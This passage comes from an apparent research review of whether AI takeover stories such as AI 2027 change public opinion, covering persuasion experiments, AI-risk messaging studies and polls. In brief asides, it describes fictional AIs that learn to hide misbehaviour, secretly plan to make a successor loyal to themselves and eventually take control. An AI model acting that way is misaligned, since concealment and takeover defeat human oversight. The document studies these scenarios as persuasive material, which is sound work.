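The chance that events unfold this way is therefore about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable might finish the story thinking the ending is likely, even though their own judgements of the steps imply this low figure. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

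Defenders of scenarios can fairly reply that nobody needs to believe the exact story, because it illustrates a class of outcomes that is more probable than any single path to them. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model, a whistleblower leaks a memo and a committee votes 6–4 to continue. If three of the ten steps are incidental like these, meaning a takeover could happen without them, and the other seven each keep their 80% probability, the probability of takeover rises to 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Routes outside the story would raise it further. The 11% is therefore a minimum for the probability of takeover.

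To use this reply, though, a reader has to estimate how much the other routes to takeover add to the story's probability, and the story gives little help with that. Good outcomes also include many paths that no one has written down. A world in which AI progress stalls for several mundane reasons, or in which engineers fix a series of minor faults, makes a dull story, so someone who judges likelihood by what comes easily to mind will probably undercount such worlds.

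A detailed story can also correct an estimate that was low only because the reader couldn't see how the event might happen. The forecasters' two answers were inconsistent, but that doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps 0.47% was too high, or perhaps 0.14% was too low because the people who gave it hadn't thought of a crisis over Poland. Whether *AI 2027* corrects a particular reader's estimate depends on what they had considered before, so we can't tell from their change of belief alone.

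### How long the effect lasts

Officials often act months after they read something, so it matters whether a story's effect lasts. In an online experiment described in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) showed 984 people either a statistic summarising many reviews of an imaginary product or a single review with some descriptive detail, then asked them to guess whether a randomly chosen review was positive. Statistics moved their guesses by about 20 percentage points at first, and stories by about 18. A day later, the effect was about 5 points for statistics and 12 for stories. The journal version (Graeber et al., 2024) reports that the effect shrank over one day by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

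Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. Details make a story distinctive, so other memories interfere with it less. When people saw many similar stories, the advantage disappeared, which suggests that people may remember the tenth account of an AI company losing control less well than the first. Adding context to statistics also made them easier to recall. *AI 2027* surrounds its charts with a plot, which may help readers remember them.

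A product review is a long way from human extinction, however, and one day is a short delay. The follow-ups that Oschatz and Marker examined came between one day and six months after people met the message. Their results show how far stories outperformed other messages, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
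| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | no estimate | 0.15 |
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Some psychologists had expected stories' advantage over arguments to grow through a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. This can happen when people remember a claim but forget that it came from an unreliable source. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that false claims in a fictional story persuaded readers more after two weeks than immediately. Oschatz and Marker found no general sleeper effect, and concluded that stories keep their small lead because the effects of both kinds of message fade together.

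That conclusion may be slightly too favourable to stories. Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage of stories shrank by 0.002 for each day of delay, which they treated as close to zero. But over their average delay of 62 days, that adds up to 0.12, which is most of the advantage.

Rahmani and colleagues found similar effects in studies that measured them immediately (0.27) and studies that measured them later (0.20), but the two figures come from different studies. In almost all the studies that followed the same people over time, the effects declined, though some lasted more than a year. Reading a takeover narrative once probably has a weaker effect on a decision a year later than on a conversation the same evening.

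### Video, text and a disaster film

The evidence is mixed on whether video persuades better than text. In a meta-analysis of 25 health studies, Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015), stories in audio and video had a significant effect, but printed stories did not. Choi and colleagues also found that video strengthened the effect of stories on perceived risk. By contrast, Oschatz and Marker estimated a larger advantage over other messages for printed stories (0.23) than for audio-visual ones (0.08) immediately afterwards, although the difference could be due to chance.

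*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which participants received a foreign policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with pictures, a long text without pictures, or a short summary. The video did no better than the plain long text at stirring emotions or shifting policy preferences, and slightly worse than the text with pictures, although the researchers had expected it to do best on both measures. All three long versions had larger effects than the short summary. If this applies to *AI 2027*, reading the whole scenario may affect people as much as watching the whole video, and hearing a two-sentence version may affect them less. However, an AI-generated video may affect people differently from a polished film with a good presenter.

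Participants in experiments also tend to pay more attention than ordinary audiences. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratory studies but only 0.11 in field studies, and the field effect was not clearly different from zero.

The best-known study of how ordinary people responded to a disaster story is Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Leiserowitz surveyed Americans who had and hadn't seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which sudden climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere. Of those who had seen it, 49% said it had made them more worried about global warming, 42% said it had made no difference and 1% said they were less worried. Among viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers also thought several effects of climate change more likely, and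 said they were more willing to act.

Viewers chose to buy a ticket, and people already worried about the climate may have been more likely to do so. Adjusting for age or politics can't fully remove that problem. The 49% figure is also self-reported. Still, the 11-point gap is about the size one would expect from the experiments.

The film had much less effect on the country as a whole. About a tenth of American adults saw it in cinemas, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one point. Leiserowitz found no clear shift in national opinion, although the film received more than ten times the news coverage of the main United Nations climate report of 2001.

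## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

Researchers who have directly tested messages about AI risk mostly used materials much shorter than *AI 2027*, and several of these researchers also campaign on the issue.

### Stories against statistics and arguments

The most direct test of whether stories affect concern about AI risk is *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The researchers wrote two short texts about each of several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons design. One text followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

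Both versions increased concern, but the victim stories increased it more. The gap was small but statistically significant (0.06 points, p = 0.016). The p-value and sample size imply a gap of at most about 0.11 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 advantage that Oschatz and Marker found for stories over other messages. With a gap of 0.11, a randomly chosen reader of a victim story would be more concerned than a randomly chosen reader of the statistics about 53% of the time.

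Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and Ward's team concluded that vividness explained the effect. This conclusion is less certain, because the team randomised who read about a victim but couldn't randomise how vivid a text seemed. Readers who were alarmed by a text for some other reason might also have called it vivid.

Most of the victim stories came from news reports of harm that AI had already done. The exception, a hypothetical story about someone killed or injured by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the most compelling. This is mildly encouraging for people who write about future catastrophes, but *AI 2027* makes little use of individual victims. It mainly follows companies, committees and numbered models, and in the race ending nearly everyone dies at once.

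In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared a story about losing control of AI with three arguments for worrying about it. In the story, companies keep training away their AIs' visible misbehaviour, and the AIs learn to hide it and eventually run everything. The arguments were that experts are worried, that AIs pursue goals too literally, and that humanity resembles an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. Each text had 25 American readers, who then rated how much it had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

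The story scored 1.88, ahead of expert opinion (1.52), the eight-year-old (1.36) and literal goals (1.24). Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). The story's lead over the three arguments combined is 0.51 points, with a plausible range from about 0 to 1. Even that slightly overstates the lead, because the comparison wasn't planned until after the results showed which text came first. The story was also the longest text, and people spent over four minutes on it, compared with one and a half to three and a quarter minutes on the others. It also included some of the arguments, since part of it is a debate between two people about whether to release a new model.

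AI experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on or study machine learning. The 111 who took part each read one randomly chosen passage. One passage came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field picked as a vivid near-future scenario. The others were an argument by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

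Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers barely changed, and the passages didn't differ significantly in their effects. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

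Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know least about alignment research, and suggested that unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. If unfamiliarity were the main reason, reading about the subject should have changed their views at least somewhat, though the passages took less than five minutes to read, which is little time to make up for years of unfamiliarity.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an even smaller randomised test, in which 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the American president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. The author thinks this may have raised their estimates, but groups of about 21 are too small to show whether it did.

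### Articles, videos and bare arguments

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, tested the effect of real news coverage in ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The increase was about 4.8 percentage points larger for videos than for articles, but their content also differed, so the format may not be the reason.

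The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven articles and videos. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the mean estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 points, one of the smallest increases. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, but trust in the outlet can't explain a gap between two articles in the same magazine. A Fox News video did about as well as *The Economist* on this measure, even though viewers trusted Fox less. With only 50 people per item, much of the variation could be due to chance.

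Participants also listed three events that might cause human extinction. In the first round, an average of 40% either added AI to their list afterwards or moved it up. People who have just read an article about AI causing human extinction will probably think of AI when asked this question, so the result doesn't show that they consider it more likely than before.

Short arguments had much less effect in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a set of four polls with about 570 people. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points.

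In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose answers it counted, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose overall in polling without the counterarguments. The comparison isn't randomised because the polls were separate, but it suggests that takeover narratives may also persuade people because stories rarely include objections to their own plots. This may contribute more to their persuasiveness than their characters do.

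AI Impacts also included a fake argument, which consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, possibly because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction. As one reader pointed out, someone who had started at 20% might lower their estimate after seeing that figure.

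Wilson's participants seem far more persuadable than this, since 79% of them said they were more concerned after reading. Wilson's texts were longer, and it is easier to raise people's concern than their probability estimates. The difference in questions probably matters too. Wilson asked people whether the reading had affected them, which encourages them to say yes out of politeness. AI Impacts asked for the same number twice and compared the answers.

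A nearer date may not make a takeover narrative more alarming. In a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon, a professor at UC Merced, and colleagues, people read short texts in which experts predicted that AI would threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the two nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060. Losing a job is very different from losing control of the world, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the "2027" in *AI 2027* accounts for much of its persuasive effect.

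### Doom and present harms

Critics of AI doom stories often say the stories distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. They randomly assigned participants to see either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present-day harms or its benefits. They use "narrative" to mean a general way of describing the danger, so no participant read a story with a plot.

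The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The question was slightly muddled because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so a reader could give a higher rating after deciding that AI is powerful enough to end humanity, while still doubting that it will. On a ten-point version of the scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

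The experiments showed no consistent sign that catastrophic headlines distract people from present-day harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third and larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People in every group of that experiment thought present-day harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

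That lower starting point may explain a result from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages would be most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least motivating. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

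This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them changes minds. Even if all 18 worked well, one would still come last. Trippenbach and his colleagues also had a view to defend, since two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public around everyday concerns. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that stories always help. One of the least popular messages was a very short story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," which scored badly enough to lower the average for the whole mental health theme.

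### An evening with one of the book's authors

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed common objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised them, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

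Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise because it started at 93%, and it ended at 96%.

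The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it.) The result for experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might well look back and decide that they had known only a little. This could produce some of the pattern by itself.

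I think the pattern could still be real, because people who have already heard the case for AI risk have less to learn from hearing it again.

### Human-sounding language

Takeover narratives describe AIs that want things, make plans and tell lies. Some critics of AI writing think such language misleads readers regardless of the text's argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 718 Americans. Each read a packet of seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Half the packets described these systems in human-like terms, and the other half had the same content in plainer terms. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them".

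The wording made little or no difference. With the two technologies combined, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 questions, including questions about losing control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other. This is only partial evidence that the wording of takeover narratives has no effect, because the packets were neutral explainers. Calling a recommendation system "smart" is much milder than describing Agent-4 secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself.

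Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about severe AI risks. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. But the results on loss of control, the question closest to AI takeover, were inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real change. Or the packet may have worsened people's opinion of AI in general without convincing them of this particular danger.

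### How far to trust the results

| Study | People | Material | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 | Short text about an AI harm | Victim or statistics | Victim ahead by 0.06 points |
| Wilson | 100 | Story or argument | The four texts with each other | Story ahead, but could be chance |
| Field | 111 experts, 87 after the reading | Passage on AI risk | *WIRED* article | No significant difference |
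| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | Article or video | Before and after | Extinction estimate up 6.8 percentage points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | Article or video | Before and after | Up about 4 to 11 percentage points |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | Short argument | Before and after, plus a fake argument | Up 1.3 percentage points |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Five headlines | No headlines | AI's capacity for catastrophe up 0.25–0.28 on a five-point scale |
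| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | 18 short messages | The messages with each other | Existential risk ranked last |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Talk and discussion | Before and after | Up 6 percentage points |
| Hou and colleagues, wording | 718 | Human-like language | Plainer language | Little or no effect |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" | 97 | Articles on severe risks | Before and after | More negative about AI, unclear on loss of control |

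The largest increases in people's estimates come from studies without a control group. In those studies, anything that changes people's answers between the two surveys counts as an effect of the message, including answering the question a second time. People's answers to these questions are unstable. When AI Impacts had people answer with a slider, they changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Before anyone had read an argument, people gave much lower estimates when they answered with buttons than when they typed a number.

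People can also usually tell what the researchers hope to hear. Someone who gives an estimate, reads an article about extinction and then gets the same question again can easily guess which way their answer is supposed to move. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines and so got no such hint, and some of the 0.28-point increase may come from people going along with the headlines they had just read. Ward's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because both of her groups read something worrying about AI.

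Some of the audiences had largely made up their minds beforehand. The median person at the Harvard event put the risk at around 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that argues for AI risk, whose creators ask users to rate how far it changed their minds. One creator noted that some people score it 0 out of 10 because they already agreed. A few AI safety researchers gave it positive scores, which the same creator found suspicious.

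Many of the researchers also want the messages to work. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Wilson thinks that safe AI requires a "massive mainstream global movement", and the Existential Risk Observatory exists to raise awareness. Wilson still reported plainly that the differences between the texts weren't significant, but such researchers have reason to choose outcomes that tend to go up and to describe the results generously. The Observatory, for example, found that the share of people who named AI as an extinction risk before seeing any message rose from 6.9% to 12.3% between its two rounds. It reported this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%.

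None of the studies in the table reports a follow-up even a week later. This may matter for both the size of the effects and the comparison between stories and arguments. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, stories had a larger effect than statistics only after a day. If the same is true of messages about AI, a survey taken right after reading would miss most of a story's advantage.

### The experiment nobody has run

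Nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of *AI 2027*, or any other full takeover scenario, with an argument of equal length. Field's study came closest, but it compared a short passage from *Situational Awareness* with arguments by other writers on other themes, and it had only 87 readers.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the missing experiment, though it covers a different subject. Participants wrote a story, with an AI's help, about how a policy failure might affect their own lives. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same issue, and another used the same writing tool on an irrelevant subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The first comparison tests whether the new format works better than an ordinary story, and the second tests whether it has any effect.

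Their results also show that measuring how people feel isn't enough. In an experiment on science funding, writing the story made the problem feel much closer to home, by 0.80 standard deviations compared with irrelevant writing. But support for funding rose by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. In a second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, closeness rose by 0.90 and support for protective measures by 0.67. A takeover narrative might likewise frighten people a great deal but barely change their politics, or it might change their politics too.

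For AI takeover, the experiment would need three texts of equal length, with readers assigned to them at random:

- an abridged *AI 2027* with the race ending
- an essay that makes the same claims about automated research, deceptive AIs and competition with China, but has no characters, dates or plot
- an article on something unrelated.

The same person should write both the scenario and the essay. Otherwise, if the scenario persuaded more people, that might only be because Scott Alexander writes better than whoever wrote the essay. Ideally, several writers would each produce a pair, so that the result didn't depend on one story and one essay.

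Participants would answer questions about AI takeover a week before reading, mixed in with questions on other subjects, and again a month after, in what looked like an unrelated survey. This would make it harder for them to guess what the researchers wanted. The questions should cover how likely participants think takeover is, how worried they are and whether they support particular policies. They should also include a choice that costs participants a little money, such as donating part of their payment to a relevant charity. The researchers would have to include everyone they assigned to a text in the analysis, even people who stopped halfway, because if more people finish the story than the essay, that is part of the story's effect.

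The number of people needed depends mostly on how small an effect the experiment should be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

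Oschatz and Marker's estimate of the advantage of stories, 0.14, is a reasonable value for d. Without the earlier survey (r = 0), the formula gives 21 ÷ 0.0196, or about 1,070 people per group. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.6 with the later ones, which is a guess, the number falls to about 690. If 30% of people don't come back after a month, the researchers would have to start with about 980 per group, or just under 3,000 in total.

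A study planned from Wilson's pilot would be far smaller. The story's lead of 0.51 points is about 0.47 standard deviations, for which the formula with r = 0 gives only 95 people per group. But small pilots often exaggerate effects, especially when you pick out the text that did best. If the true advantage were 0.14 standard deviations, a study with 95 people per group would have only about a 16% chance of detecting it.

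A study of 3,000 people would be too small to detect a very small advantage. Oschatz and Marker estimated the advantage for beliefs alone at 0.02, and detecting that would take more than 30,000 people per group. A study of 3,000 would still be useful, because it would measure the difference to within about 0.085 standard deviations either way. A result near zero would mean the scenario has no advantage large enough to matter over a well-written essay, at least among people who agree to read either one.

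This experiment wouldn't be very expensive. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 per person for a session that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, paying 2,940 participants would cost about $49,000, before fees and the follow-up survey. 80,000 Hours spent about the same in direct costs on its *AI 2027* video.

Officials would be much harder to recruit. With 100 legislative staff per text and the same assumptions about their earlier answers, the experiment could reliably detect only an advantage of at least 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice what the research on stories suggests.

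## Public opinion and political mobilisation

Polls on AI measure both concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about it, and salience, which is how high they rank it among other issues. Most Americans want AI developed cautiously, and about half are more concerned than excited about it, but hardly any call it the country's main problem. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbying and officials' own preferences mostly determine policy on it.

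### Concern since 2023

Few pollsters have asked about AI takeover in the same words year after year. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and were surprised to find AGI almost absent from them. The best available poll series ask about AI in general, except for a YouGov question on whether AI could end the human race.

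| Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 50% | – |
| are concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | 46% | 37% in March, 43% in June | – |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| think so, aged 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 75% | 73% | 79% |

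Pew's figure was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, so nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular and well before *AI 2027* was published.

In 2025, YouGov polled 1,000 people before the scenario's release on 3 April and 1,000 after it. The share who were concerned was 37% in the first poll and 43% in the second, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles such figures. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so concern probably did rise, though it was still slightly below its April 2023 level.

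Readers of *AI 2027* can't account for much of that rise. The United States has about 265 million adults, so even if all of the website's nearly one million early visitors had been American adults who arrived unconcerned and left concerned, the national figure would have risen by only 0.4 points. Podcasts and news coverage brought the story to more people, but the public was hearing other warnings at the same time. In late May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

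The 80,000 Hours video had a larger audience, but its effect would also be too small for polls to pick up. Suppose that all 8.9 million views by December 2025 came from different American adults, who would make up about 3.4% of the total. Suppose also that watching it raised the share who were concerned by 11 points, the gap Leiserowitz found for *The Day After Tomorrow*. The national figure would then rise by:

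0.034 × 11 ≈ 0.4 points

A pollster would need to interview more than 100,000 people each time to detect a change that small.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points between those surveys. This rise only reversed an earlier fall, and the details suggest causes other than fear of a takeover. Adults under 30 changed most. The share in that group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

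Young adults may also have been the most likely to watch the video. Their view of AI worsened by 11 points, but there are roughly 50 million of them, so even if they had accounted for all the video's views, the same 11-point effect would explain only about 2 points of that decline. No abrupt change in these series can be attributed to either release.

### Support for slowing down

Large majorities wanted slower or more careful AI development before either work appeared. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security rather than reduce them to develop AI as quickly as possible. Only 9% preferred the faster approach, and 11% were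 unsure.

Later polls gave similar results. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never developed. A 2026 poll reported 68% support for a bill to slow AI. These figures don't form a trend, because the questions covered different things: speed, rules, a ban and a bill. They do suggest that support for caution was already high, so takeover narratives could increase it less than their writers might have assumed.

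This support may also be weaker than it looks. In the same Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead. Someone who tells a pollster they support a bill to slow AI might oppose it after hearing that it would benefit China.

### How few people put AI first

Gallup's standard measure of salience, used in its May 2026 survey, is the open question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Respondents answer in their own words, so they mention AI only if they think of it unprompted.

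*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a poll from October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4, in which 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. People also quote a forecast from *AI 2027* that only 4% would give this answer to Gallup's question in 2027, which would fit the months before the leak.

AI has barely registered in polls so far. McGuire noted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that it did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll, although he expects it to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. A Metaculus forecasting question about January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, lists as one consideration that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% for three years. Forecasters still expected a big increase, with the estimate on Metaculus at 11.7%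 at one point and 19.3% at another.

Other pollsters asked similar questions just before the November 2026 midterm elections. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. That is the closest recent equivalent to Gallup's figure, and it would have to grow almost sevenfold within a year to reach the scenario's 20%.

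Even at 3%, AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In the *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, it ranked above crime, gun policy and racism, though with under 1%. Gizmodo reported that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, but had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

A widely disliked technology can stay politically unimportant for a long time. A commentator quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) pointed out that Americans have viewed social media negatively for ten years without any meaningful political action. The risk of extinction from AI gets even less public attention than AI in general. In 2023 Rethink Priorities polls, also listed by Longterm Wiki, 59% of respondents agreed that reducing this risk should be a priority, but only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause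 of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

An event could quickly make AI a more salient political issue. In a discussion reported by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it will take "a crisis" to do so. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, drew a parallel with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

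### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have been adequately tested and have failed to mobilise the public. When they published their paper in November 2025, the danger had been in the news for three years, with open letters, summits and statements by famous scientists, but people were still not demanding action. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, and the lawsuit that followed.

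They offer three psychological explanations and apply them directly to the two works:

- People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may attract attention and then put people off.
- People underestimate exponential growth. The acceleration in *AI 2027* therefore feels unrealistic, and readers can dismiss it.
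- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The first explanation is the weakest. Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory project, failed to reproduce a classic result of terror management theory, though the theory's defenders dispute the analysis. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that warnings of mortal danger prompted them and others in the AI safety community to act. They treat this community as an exception and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

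The second applies less obviously to a story than to a chart. *AI 2027* describes the acceleration month by month, so readers don't have to extrapolate a curve themselves. It is unclear whether this helps, because the message test used single sentences.

The third explanation has the best support, and it fits the finding that Ward's victim stories raised concern more than statistics did. It also explains why some messages about AI motivate people more than others, even when people are about equally worried about the harms involved. In polling that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the same as for its effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). Messages may motivate people more when they can picture the harm happening to someone they know.

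Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead. They expect this to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. They argue that people already see AI as part of an economy that works against them, so campaigners don't have to persuade them to care about something new. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) similarly reports that 79% worry that the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces. In a poll reported by Fortune (2026), 80% wanted the government to start preparing programmes now to help workers through the transition.

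Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the case for jobs. People in their focus groups cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs can also be an argument for building more AI infrastructure. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that labour unions had helped defeat restrictions on data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania.

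In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to expect fear of job loss to mobilise the public. In their scenario, 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington in late 2026, when many fear for their jobs. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the fictional AI company OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, because they see AI as a plot by technology companies to take their jobs. Misalignment becomes a public issue only after a leak in October, and even then legislators cite job loss as one reason to stop AI.

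### Petitions and candidates

The Statement on Superintelligence looks like a counterexample. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, the day after Trippenbach and colleagues finished the survey for their message test. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

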